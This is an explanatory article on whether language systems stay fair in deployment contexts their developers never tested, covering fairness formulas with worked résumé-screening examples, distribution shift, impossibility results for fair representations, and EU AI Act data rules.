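# Fairness of language systems in deployment contexts not seen in training

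## What do fairness and deployment context mean for a language system?

A language system is software that reads or writes text using a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict missing or following words. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, banks to answer customers, and doctors to summarise notes. Fairness researchers study whether these systems treat some people worse than others because of a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race, caste, age or religion that people consider an unfair basis for treating someone differently.

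Developers train and test a language system in some settings, and other people then use it in settings the developers did not know about. A system that treated two groups alike in testing may treat them differently in a new setting. How likely this is, and whether anyone can find out beforehand, depends on the definition of fairness and on how the new setting differs from the tested ones.

### From model to product

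The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a general-purpose system is built in stages. Developers collect and filter text, then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Next they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers. A company can also adapt a model without further training by prompting it, which means writing instructions and examples into its input. The model is then combined with an interface, filters and other software to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5.

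Different companies may handle different stages of building and using a language system, and each makes choices that affect fairness. The company that pretrains the model chooses the text and the filters. Whoever fine-tunes it decides what counts as a good answer. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model writes the prompt, sets the passing score for applications and decides whether a person reviews rejections. The recruiter decides how far to trust the score. The company that pretrained the model may not know about any of these later choices.

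### Refusing people and depicting them

A language system can wrong people by what it gives them or by how it portrays them. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms for these wrongs, allocational harm and representational harm. A system does allocational harm when it distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs or credit, unfairly between social groups. A screener that rejects qualified women does this even if its only output is a number. Representational harm occurs when a system shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist, so a chatbot that mocks a caste does harm even if nobody loses a job over it.

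Researchers have often cited allocational harm to motivate their work but measured representational harm. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. About one paper in six mentioned both an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocational one. For stereotypes, the distant harm was usually an imagined effect on résumé filtering. To study whether a stereotype in a model affects hiring decisions, researchers compare intrinsic metrics, which measure the model itself, with extrinsic metrics, which measure its performance on a task.

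*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise account of representational harm, using a distinction from the philosophy of language between what an utterance does and what follows from it. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and the arrival of the salt is an effect. On this account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are acts a system performs in producing text, and the harm is their effect, chiefly the entrenchment of a social hierarchy. The paper defines stereotyping as treating the members of a group as alike, as different from other people, and as authentic members because of some trait, so flattering generalisations count too. Scoring a system's outputs measures its behaviour but not what readers come to believe, which also depends on who they are and where they encounter the text.

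Some harms appear only across many outputs. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, give the example of a sentence that calls a doctor "he". The sentence is harmless alone, but a system that makes most doctors male may do harm over thousands of outputs. To detect this, a tester has to compare how often the system makes doctors male and how often it makes them female.

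### Fairness as a formula

Write Ŷ for a system's decision, with 1 as the favourable one, and Y for the correct decision, with 1 meaning "qualified". Write A for the sensitive attribute, and let it take two values, a and b. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The bar means "given that". The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. The related "80% rule" from the legal literature compares the two rates as a ratio and allows some difference.

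Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires equal rates among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0, the formula equalises the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who pass. With y = 1, it equalises the share of qualified people who pass, and so also the false negative rate, the share of qualified people the system turns away. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) measure a violation as the average of the difference in false negative rates and the difference in false positive rates.

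In this invented example, a résumé screener reviews 100 applicants from each of two groups and passes 30 from each. The pass rates are equal, so the demographic parity gap is 0. In each group, 40 applicants are qualified, and the screener chooses as follows.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 6 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
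| Pass rate | 30% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 16/40 = 40% | 28/40 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 6/60 = 10% | 18/60 = 30% |

The equalized odds gap is ½ × |0.40 − 0.70| + ½ × |0.10 − 0.30| = 0.25. The screener passes as many people from group b as from group a, but it chooses poorly within group b and rejects most of that group's qualified applicants. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without any intent to discriminate, when developers have little training data about one of the groups.

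They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect decision. If 40 applicants in group a and 20 in group b were qualified, a screener that made no mistakes would pass 40 and 20. It would satisfy equalized odds exactly but miss demographic parity by 0.20. The reply is that equalized odds depends on an accurate record of who was qualified. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use policing as an example. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records there overstate crime, and equal error rates measured against arrests leave the unfairness in place. Hiring records based on prejudiced managers' ratings have the same defect.

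Kusner and colleagues' own definition concerns individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from membership changed as well:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a)

The equation must hold for every possible decision y. X stands for everything else the system's users can observe about the person, and A←b means "with the attribute set to b". The right-hand side describes a situation nobody has observed, so calculating it requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for the causal relations among the attribute, the other features and unobserved background factors. The analyst infers the background factors from what is known about the person, sets A to b, and recalculates everything that A influences.

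Their example of a car insurer shows why hiding the attribute is not enough. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also drive red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour therefore overcharges members of that race, even though it never uses race to set prices.

Testers of language systems usually settle for an easier test, the counterfactual pair: two inputs that are alike except for a cue to a sensitive attribute, such as the name on a résumé. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (LLMs are large language models), Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that a realistic counterfactual would differ in more than the features visible in the text. An applicant who had grown up in another group might have gone to other schools and held other jobs. If the score changes when a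 tester swaps the names, the system is responding to the name, but an unchanged score is little evidence of how the system treats the rest of the résumé.

### The parts of a deployment context

These formulas can be computed only after someone specifies which people and which decision they cover. That specification is part of the deployment context, the setting in which people use a system. For a résumé screener, the context includes the task (say, ranking applicants for a nursing post), the users (recruiters), the people affected (applicants, who don't use the system themselves), the language of the résumés, the place and the time. It also includes the surrounding text, such as the prompt and any other documents the model receives, and how the output is used, which might be as an automatic rejection or a note for a human reader. Rauh and colleagues group these elements more coarsely into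 textual, application and social context. They also include more kinds of people among those affected, since a text can harm those it mentions, those who read it, those in whose name the system writes it, or society at large.

Changing one part of the deployment context can reverse what fairness requires. Suppose an employer's system reads this sentence in a staff file: "She is seven months pregnant." If the task is to rank staff for promotion, a fair system gives the woman the same rank with the sentence as without it. If the task is to calculate leave, a system that ignores the sentence treats her unfairly. Only the task differs between the two cases. Anthis and colleagues make the same point about gender, which a lender may want to keep out of a loan decision but which someone drafting an email about a gendered conflict at work may need to mention. A developer who removed gender information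 from the model to suit the lender would make the model worse for the person writing the email.

The surrounding text can matter as much as the task. "They should all be killed" is alarming by itself, but in an example from Rauh and colleagues, the sentence before it mentions experiments with a bug in them, so it no longer reads as a threat. A test that scores isolated sentences would get this case wrong.

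### What "unseen" means

A deployment context is unseen at a given stage of development if the people who carried out that stage did not represent it in their data or tests. For example, a company might fine-tune a screening model on English applications for engineering jobs, and a hospital in Lisbon might then use it to choose nurses. That context is unseen in fine-tuning, although the pretraining data may well have contained Portuguese nursing résumés. If the company checked for bias only by swapping men's names for women's, then age discrimination is unseen in test design, whatever the training data contained.

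The training stage has to be named because outsiders can seldom show that a model has never met something. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked whether the public could tell how much of the test data for 30 models was also in their training data. The public could tell for nine models, in four cases because the developers had released the training data under open licences. Disclosure was still poor a year later, when Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed the size, languages and subject areas of their training data, gave outsiders access to it or explained how to replicate it. Eight companies did none of these, and no company adequately disclosed the overlap with its tests.

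The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum each summary must include, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, grades these summaries. By early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. AIAL gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for the Swiss model Apertus earned an A and an A+.

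The low grades reflect a lack of the detail needed to search the training data for a particular context. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, without stating which version they had used. Even with complete data, a search could show whether the collection contains nursing résumés in Portuguese, but not that a hospital will one day use a score to reject people automatically.

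### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from the data its developers built or tested it on. In one form, the people or texts change, so P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes. Lechner and colleagues, whose proofs concern what a fixed encoding of data can guarantee, describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch where 80 people from the first group and 37 from the second apply for loans. If only the group sizes changed, a rule that approved both groups at equal rates would still do so. The rates diverge when the kind of person who applies changes within a group, as may happen between bank branches, university programmes or admission years.

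Shift can also change the right answer for the same input, so that P(Y | X) changes. Suppose the employer in the résumé example stops requiring a degree, and 20 of the rejected applicants in group b had been unqualified only because they lacked one. Group b now has 60 qualified applicants, of whom 12 pass, and 40 unqualified ones, of whom 18 pass. Its false negative rate rises from 70% to 80% and its false positive rate from 30% to 45%. If nothing changes in group a, the equalized odds gap grows from 0.25 to 0.375. The demographic parity gap stays at 0 because the screener's decisions are the same.

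## Why can the contexts of use not be listed before training?

A cautious developer might try to write down every deployment context before training, then test the finished system in each one. Researchers give several reasons why this would fail, and they often run together four claims that are better kept apart:

1. There are too many contexts to test.
2. The developer does not know about many of them.
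3. Some come into being only after the system's release.
4. Contexts differ in what fairness requires, so one standard could not cover the list even if somebody completed it.

Developers cannot list every context of use before training because nobody has thought of some uses yet. If firms reported what they use models for, developers would know of more contexts, but not of these future ones. Faster computers would make a long list easier to test, but even with a complete list and unlimited computing power, a developer would still have to decide what counts as fair treatment in each context.

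### Counting the contexts

Suppose a developer distinguishes 20 tasks, 50 languages, 40 social groups, 10 kinds of user and 10 settings, such as hospitals and courts. These numbers are invented, and low. They give

20 × 50 × 40 × 10 × 10 = 4,000,000

combinations, or 400 million prompts at 100 prompts each. Some tests put two groups into the same prompt, for example by asking which of two applicants to interview. Forty groups make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and replacing the groups with pairs raises the total to 78 million combinations and 7.8 billion prompts.

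A hundred prompts is also a small sample. If a screener passes about half the applicants from each of two groups, and the tester tries 100 unrelated applications per group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between the pass rates. Reducing that to 5 points requires about 770 applications per group, which raises even the smaller count to about 3 billion prompts.

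The developer has no way to complete a list of contexts, and this is a stronger argument than the number of combinations. If running and scoring a prompt cost a tenth of a cent, 400 million prompts would cost $400,000, which a large developer could afford. Many of the combinations would be nearly alike, and others would hardly ever occur. A tester could also estimate from a random sample how often the system treats groups unequally, but would need the full list to draw that sample.

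### Dimensions nobody thought to include

The five dimensions in the count leave out the date, the text surrounding a request and what people do with the output, which are also part of the deployment context. Adding five ways of using the output would raise the number of combinations from 4 million to 20 million. Missing dimensions are also hard to notice in the results. A table has an empty column if a tester skips Portuguese, but it looks complete if the tester never thinks of caste.

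Caste is a real example. Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, point out that most research on the fairness of language models concerns Western societies. A test that swaps men's names for women's, or typically white American names for typically Black ones, has no question about caste in it. A model could do well on such a test and still rank a Dalit applicant below a Brahmin one. (Dalits belong to castes that others once treated as untouchable, and Brahmins stand at the top of the traditional order.)

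Nawale and colleagues built a test for India, INDIC-BIAS, by asking 22 annotators from different regions and communities to write down stereotypes they knew from experience. Five sociologists then vetted the stereotypes. The benchmark contains 20,000 scenario templates. In one task, the model reads two versions of a sentence about a pickpocket, identical except for the man's group, and is asked which is more plausible, where the best response is to refuse to choose.

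The researchers ran the benchmark on 14 models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In plausibility scenarios about crime, the models picked Dalits in nearly 70% of comparisons and Brahmins in fewer than 35%. Newer models have since replaced these and may produce different figures. But the gap was in the earlier tests, so newer models don't fill it.

Nawale and colleagues acknowledge that INDIC-BIAS has gaps. It covers 12 religions in a country with more than 80, and 19 of over 730 officially recognised tribes. It also covers 24 castes and 30 regional identities, for a total of 85 groups. The benchmark compares every pair within a category, which gives 276 pairs for castes alone, but it does not test combinations such as a person's caste and religion together. One caste, one religion and one region could combine in 8,640 ways, which would make over 37 million pairs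 to compare. Many of those combinations describe nobody, since some castes exist only in certain regions. Identifying the combinations that do describe people takes local knowledge that a developer in California may not have.

### Contexts the developer has not heard of

Some contexts are missing from a developer's list even though other people know about them. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that platforms such as Hugging Face distribute models that other companies made. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can see the prompts but usually not how people use the answers. If it lets people download the model, it may see neither.

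Other contexts do not exist yet when a model is trained. *Dubious Debiasing*, a 2024 workshop paper by Anthis, Lum and colleagues, described the uses of language models as "evolving every month". It listed writing code, telling bedtime stories, planning travel and labelling data among its examples, and noted that fairness researchers had not examined many of these tasks closely. A system can also make a new practice practical. Few employers used to send each rejected applicant a page of personal advice, because writing it took too long. An employer that starts doing so with a language model creates a context with no past records to test on, and the advice might be more encouraging to some groups than to others.

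People also adapt to the systems used to judge them. Once applicants know that software screens their résumés, they rewrite them, perhaps with another language model, and the software then receives documents unlike any from the years before its release. The standard of fairness can also change. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that new laws and court cases change the legal meaning of discrimination, while campaigns and cultural change alter what people will accept. A system can therefore become unfair by a standard that nobody held when its developer tested it, even if its task and users stay the same.

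### From many contexts to no fair model

Anthis and colleagues combine these points into a general argument. It can be set out in five premises:

1. A group measure such as demographic parity applies to a particular population.
2. A general-purpose model has no particular population, because people use it on many populations and for many purposes.
3. Each population and purpose can call for a different set of sensitive attributes.
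4. Fairness in one context can require removing information that another context needs.
5. Nobody has a reliable way to alter a model so that the information is missing only where it should be.

They conclude that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across many contexts.

Courts illustrate the first two premises. Developers usually check a tool that predicts reoffending against the people of one jurisdiction, with its own mix of ages and races, and this cannot ensure that the tool is fair elsewhere. Someone can also get this kind of prediction by typing a defendant's characteristics into a general-purpose model. The model's answer then depends on a huge body of text rather than a database of defendants, so there is no obvious population to check it against. Anthis and colleagues also rely on a theorem by Lechner and colleagues about models that must be fair on every population.

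Fairness definitions that do not compare groups have a related problem. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so someone has to define "similar". Two nurses might count as similar if they have the same qualifications and experience, but those criteria do not help compare two patients or two tenants. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model. Researchers often struggle to build one for a single task, and a general-purpose model would need causal models covering all its tasks.

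Anthis and colleagues support the premise about conflicting needs with the example of doctors, who may be unable to choose a treatment without knowing a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant, facts that a lender has to disregard. If a developer removed every attribute that is sensitive in some context, the model would probably have too little information to be useful in any context.

Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop the argument mathematically, and that the result of a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions. They say someone may still find a definition of fairness for general-purpose systems that avoids the problem. They also leave open how closely a model could satisfy the existing measures in real settings, which matters more to most users than whether it satisfies them perfectly.

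The last premise looks the most doubtful. It assumes that making a model fair means changing what the model contains, but a model can keep a fact such as an employee's pregnancy and use it to calculate leave without using it to rank staff for promotion. Anthis and colleagues consider a similar idea, that models may eventually be able to follow a general written instruction to apply whatever kind of fairness the context requires. They warn that the model's own blind spots would affect how it did this. The model would also need information about the context, which the prompt may leave out. For example, a prompt can ask for a score from 1 to 10 without mentioning that the employer rejects everyone below 6.

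So the argument gives good reason to doubt any blanket assurance that a language model is fair. Anthis and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2024, when they objected to a general "stamp" or "certificate" of fairness. The argument gives less reason to think that a model must be unfair in any particular context, and they called fairness in particular use cases achievable.

### The portability trap

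Selbst and colleagues described the problem of differing standards before general-purpose language models were in wide use. A tool designed for one social context can mislead or do harm when reused in another, which they call the portability trap. They trace the habit of reusing tools this way to programmers' training, which teaches them to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages the habit by grouping problems by their mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no predictions, so the same algorithm seems to suit all three. Researchers then tried to make fairness equally portable. One well-regarded paper proposed a "wrapper" that could be put around any such algorithm to make its results fair.

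The three predictions affect people differently. A résumé screener that wrongly rejects someone ends that person's application, while one that wrongly passes someone wastes an interview for the employer. In a criminal court, wrongly labelling a defendant as dangerous can keep that person in jail. A developer who wants equal error rates therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and cannot work that out from the mathematics. Selbst and colleagues accept that people may disagree with their judgement about these cases, but argue that any such disagreement will also be about hiring and jail.

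Two courts can differ as much as a court and an employer. In most American jurisdictions that use risk scores, the score is only a recommendation, and judges do not follow it consistently. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups before trial. In one court, the judge follows every recommendation, so both groups are released at the same rate. In another, the judge follows every recommendation for group A but overrules a quarter of the recommended releases for group B, so 60 defendants from group A are released and 45 from group B. The tool's recommendations satisfy demographic parity in both courts, but the second court's decisions do not.

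Engineers have methods for moving a model from one setting to another by adjusting for distribution shift. Selbst and colleagues argue that such methods represent a context only as a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The methods can account for a court where defendants are younger, or where a given record predicts reoffending less well, but not for a community that has decided to worry about a different kind of error, because that decision is not in the data.

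Standards do overlap, so a developer can do some things in advance. Raman and colleagues think the company that supplies a model should fix clear and egregious problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. But even a rule against racist language has exceptions. Historians and county officials search old property deeds for covenants that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a house. A model trained never to produce racially discriminatory language may be unable to help them find those clauses.

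### If most use is ordinary

A developer might reply that most of these contexts hardly matter, because testing a few main uses, such as writing emails, coding and looking up facts, would cover nearly everything people do with language systems. Companies that run chatbots can check this in their own records, and some have published analyses. Raman and colleagues mention Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the economic effects of AI as it spreads across sectors, and an OpenAI audit of how its chatbot answered users from different backgrounds. Outsiders could not have done that audit because they do not have the conversations.

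If use is concentrated, a developer could test the most common contexts thoroughly and leave most of the 4 million combinations untested. This would address the problem of numbers well, but the other problems less well. A count of tasks does not show the rest of the context. For example, "editing a letter" might mean editing a student's thank-you note or a landlord's eviction notice. A company also cannot count conversations with copies of its model that other people run on their own computers.

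Rare uses can also add up to many conversations. If the tested contexts account for 99% of a service's 100 million conversations a day, a million a day fall outside them. If those are spread evenly over 10,000 contexts, each gets 100 a day, which is far too few to appear in a published percentage but enough for a hospital to sort all its job applications.

How often people use a system in a given context is also a poor measure of how much harm it can do there. Raman and colleagues want regulators to consider the scale of use together with how serious the decisions are, whether people can avoid or contest them, and which groups bear the harm. They give organ transplant allocation as an example where even a small system may need close scrutiny. Some uses may be rare because the system performs poorly at them. Anthis and colleagues note that models already perform worse in languages with little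 training text. Speakers of these languages who get poor answers may stop asking, which shrinks their share of the usage records. A developer who tested contexts in proportion to their use would then give those speakers the least attention.

### Leaving it to the deployer

The hospital knows which jobs it is filling, in which language, and what happens to the applicants it turns down. It may not matter, then, that the developer cannot list every context, as long as each organisation tests its own. Raman and colleagues take this idea seriously and divide the work between providers, who make a general-purpose model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product or use it internally, though a company can be both.

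| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A company that sells access to its model | A shop with a customer-service chatbot |
| What it should disclose | Which organisations it supplies, and in which fields | Which social groups its users belong to, how it personalises answers, and what it uses the system for |
| What it should test | How its choices in training and fine-tuning affect later unfairness | How the system treats people in its own setting, before and after release |

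The proposal calls for information that would let people judge each case, rather than a required outcome such as pass rates within 80% of each other, because the right outcome depends on the context. If a screener turns out to discriminate, a record of who supplied what to whom also makes it harder for the provider and the deployer to blame each other. Providers that cannot afford the research should disclose more so that outsiders can do it.

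This would help when only the developer is unaware of a context, but it works less well when the deployer is unaware of it too. Microsoft, which builds models into office software, is one of the paper's examples of a deployer, yet it can hardly foresee everything its customers' employees will ask for. A recruiter might also paste résumés into a chatbot on a personal account. The employer would be best placed to test that use but may not know it is happening.

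Even a deployer that understands its context may find it hard to test the system's fairness there. Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and Raman and colleagues warn that disclosing this is not always safe for noncitizens or queer people. Tests before release depend on guesses about how people will behave. User reports after release reveal dramatic failures, but people often do not notice small, steady ones, such as when an applicant scores slightly lower because of her surname and sees only the rejection.

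Deployers may also rely too much on human review. New York City's law on automated hiring tools exempted tools with human oversight, but Raman and colleagues cite research finding that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

### The EU's rule about intended settings

The European Union's AI Act avoids the need to list every context by basing its data requirements for each "high-risk" system on the intended purpose, which the provider must state. The high-risk category covers certain uses in fields including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

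*Article 10*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends people to use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. For example, a company selling a system to screen applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal could not rely only on American engineers' résumés.

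The European Commission's companion text, *Article 42*, gives providers a reason to collect local data, because a system trained and tested on data that reflect its intended setting is presumed to meet the requirement about settings. The rules are looser than lawmakers first proposed. Raman and colleagues recall that early drafts required complete, error-free data, without the words "to the best extent possible". They also point out that even "sufficiently representative" means different things in different contexts.

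As of December 2026, these data rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

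The Act also covers uses the original provider did not intend. If a hospital uses a general-purpose assistant to rank nurses, it turns the assistant into a high-risk system and legally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The company that supplied the assistant must then cooperate, including by sharing documentation, explaining known limitations and giving technical access for testing. But it does not have to do this if it had clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. A developer that cannot list the contexts in advance can therefore exclude the high-risk ones with one general statement, and a hospital that goes ahead anyway has to test without the developer's help.

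The 2026 regulation makes such testing easier in one respect, by allowing deployers, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or religion, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The provision does not oblige them to look for bias.

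## What has been proved about guaranteeing fairness for every future task?

Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair everywhere. Their argument rests partly on a theorem about data encodings, which are simpler than language models. In 2021, Lechner and colleagues proved that if populations and tasks can change freely, no useful encoding can guarantee that every decision other people later build on it will be fair. Other researchers have proved weaker guarantees for cases where the population is known, the change is limited, or the kind of change is known.

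### An encoding for users nobody can supervise

A fair representation is an encoding of data meant to make later decisions based on it fair. A regulator or data owner transforms the records, and everyone else sees only the transformed version. A 2013 paper proposed the idea in the hope that it would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli's *Fair Representation* (2021) counts attempts to remove bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, as examples of the same approach. A pretrained language model is similar in that it turns a résumé into numbers that a company can use to make a hiring decision.

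In the mathematical setup, an encoding F gives each person x a code F(x), and a user chooses a rule that turns each code into a decision, 1 for pass or 0 for reject. If two people have the same code, every rule treats them alike. Giving everyone the same code would therefore prevent discrimination, but the user could then only pass everyone or reject everyone.

How much the encoding has to achieve depends on who uses it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of decision maker:

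- A malicious user wants to harm one group and does not care about accuracy. To protect that group, every possible rule built on the encoding must be fair. This is adversarial fairness.
- An accuracy-driven user wants the most accurate rule and ignores fairness. Here it is enough that every rule with the highest possible accuracy is fair.
- A fairness-driven user is looking for a rule that is both fair and reasonably accurate, so it is enough that one exists.

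The main theorems concern adversarial fairness. Few recruiters may be malicious, but a guarantee that held against malicious ones would also cover careless ones.

### Moving the résumé screener

The résumé screener in the earlier example passed 30 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, a and b. Suppose a second employer uses the same screener for a job whose applicants from group a are more experienced than those for the first job, and whose applicants from group b are less experienced. It passes 60 of 100 from group a and 20 of 100 from group b. The demographic parity gap rises from 0 to 0.4, although the screener has not changed.

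Someone could maximize the gap by selecting from the first pool only the 30 people from group a whom the screener passed and the 70 from group b whom it rejected. In this third pool, the screener passes everyone from group a and nobody from group b, so the gap is 1.

Lechner and colleagues prove that such a pool exists for every rule that is not constant, meaning every rule that passes some people and rejects others:

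1. Suppose the rule passes some members of group a and rejects others. Pick anyone from group b. Whatever decision that person gets, someone in group a gets the opposite one.
2. Suppose instead that the rule treats all of group a alike. Since it is not constant, somebody gets the other decision, and that person must be in group b. Pick that person and anyone from group a.
3. Either way, there is now one person from each group, and the two get opposite decisions.
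4. Take a population in which half the people are like the first person and half are like the second. One group always passes and the other never does, so the gap is 1.

If an encoding gives at least two people different codes, a rule based on those codes can give them different decisions. Therefore, no useful encoding can guarantee demographic parity on every population. The proof does not depend on how the rule works, so it also applies to a language model that gives a fixed yes or no to each résumé.

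### Changing the task

The screener also violates equalized odds on the hand-picked pool. It passes all 30 people from group a, of whom 24 are qualified, and rejects all 70 from group b, of whom 28 are qualified. The false negative rate is 0% for group a and 100% for group b, the false positive rate is 100% for group a and 0% for group b, and the equalized odds gap is 1.

Lechner and colleagues prove a general version, their Claim 2. It assumes that some people are qualified and others are not, and that the rule is not constant. Unless the rule is right about everybody or wrong about everybody, there is then a population on which its equalized odds gap is at least 0.5. In those two exceptions, error rates are equal in any population because they are all 0% or all 100%. One case in the proof relies on setting the false negative rate to zero for a group with only unqualified people, where the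 rate is otherwise undefined.

From this claim they conclude that no encoding can guarantee equalized odds for all future tasks, "even if one restricts the claim to tasks sharing a fixed marginal data distribution", that is, a fixed population. The proof does not establish the result for a fixed population, because they choose a new population to suit the rule. The published revision, *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022), leaves the sentence out of the theorem but keeps the claim in the abstract.

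The claim is still true for any rule that passes some people and rejects others in each group, as a different argument shows. The pool stays the same, with the screener passing 30 people from each group, but the task changes. Suppose the right answer in the new task is to pass exactly the 30 people from group a whom the screener passes and the 70 from group b whom it rejects. The screener then makes no mistakes in group a and is wrong about everyone in group b. Its equalized odds gap is 1, while its demographic parity gap is still 0. Shen and colleagues likewise point out that an encoding that hides group membership in the population as a whole may still reveal it among the qualified.

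That task is contrived, so it matters whether two ordinary tasks would cause trouble too. Suppose an employer uses one set of encoded résumés to choose both nurses and receptionists, from the same population, and that for at least one of the jobs the share of qualified people differs between the groups. According to Theorem 1 in the 2021 paper, no encoding can then do all of these things:

- make every rule built on it satisfy equalized odds for nursing;
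- make every rule built on it satisfy equalized odds for reception work;
- allow a perfectly accurate rule for each job.

A user who has the perfect nursing rule can also use it to choose receptionists. For the encoding to be adversarially fair, the nursing rule must therefore have equal error rates across groups even when judged by who is qualified for reception work. Likewise, the perfect reception rule must have equal error rates across groups when judged by who is qualified for nursing. A lemma shows that both conditions can hold only if each job has the same share of qualified people in both groups.

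We can see why by sorting each group into four boxes: qualified for both jobs, for nursing only, for reception only, and for neither. When the nursing rule chooses receptionists, its false negatives are the people in the reception-only box, and the people it correctly accepts are in the "both" box. Equal false negative rates therefore mean the ratio between these two boxes is the same in each group. Likewise, because the other three error rates are equal, the groups have the same ratios of nursing-only to neither, nursing-only to both, and reception-only to neither. The two groups must then have the same proportion of people in every box, and so the same share qualified for each job. Lechner and Ben-David add that the lemma also follows from an older result that a rule cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive rate parity when the groups' success rates differ. Predictive rate parity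 requires that, among people who get the same decision, the share who are qualified is the same in each group.

The lemma in the 2021 paper has an overlooked exception. Suppose 40 of 100 people in group a and 20 of 100 in group b suit a job, and the second task is to find the people who do not suit it. A perfect rule for one task is wrong about everyone in the other, so its error rates on that other task are 100% in both groups. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, although the success rates differ. An encoding that reveals only whether someone suits the job allows four rules: pass those who suit it, pass those who don't, pass everyone, or pass nobody. All four satisfy equalized odds for both tasks, and one is perfect for each task, so the theorem as first stated is false. The 2022 version corrects the theorem by excluding tasks whose labels are exact opposites. This exclusion loses little,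 since the second task is the first with the answers renamed.

Even the corrected theorem does not establish how large the unfairness must be if the user accepts small errors, a question the researchers left for later work. It also does not rule out a fairness guarantee for users who aim for accuracy. A perfect rule satisfies equalized odds in any task, so an encoding could keep all the information and rely on users to find that rule. But real users learn from only a sample of past cases and end up with imperfect rules, so this guarantee may not be enough for them. It also does not work for demographic parity, which even a perfect rule can violate.

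### When the population is known

Guarantees are possible if the designer knows the population the encoding will be used on. Shen and colleagues measure how well an encoding hides group membership by a number α. For any set of codes, they compare the share of each group whose codes fall in that set, and α is the largest difference over all sets. If α is 0.05, no rule built on the encoding can have a demographic parity gap above 5 percentage points, whatever the task.

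Equalized odds requires the encoding to separate qualified from unqualified people as well. Write β for how far it falls short of doing so, with 0 meaning perfect separation. Shen and colleagues prove that for each of seven fairness measures, including equalized odds,

unfairness ≤ C × max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the relative sizes of the groups and the share of qualified people in each. Both α and β can be zero only if the groups have equal success rates, which agrees with the theorem about nurses and receptionists.

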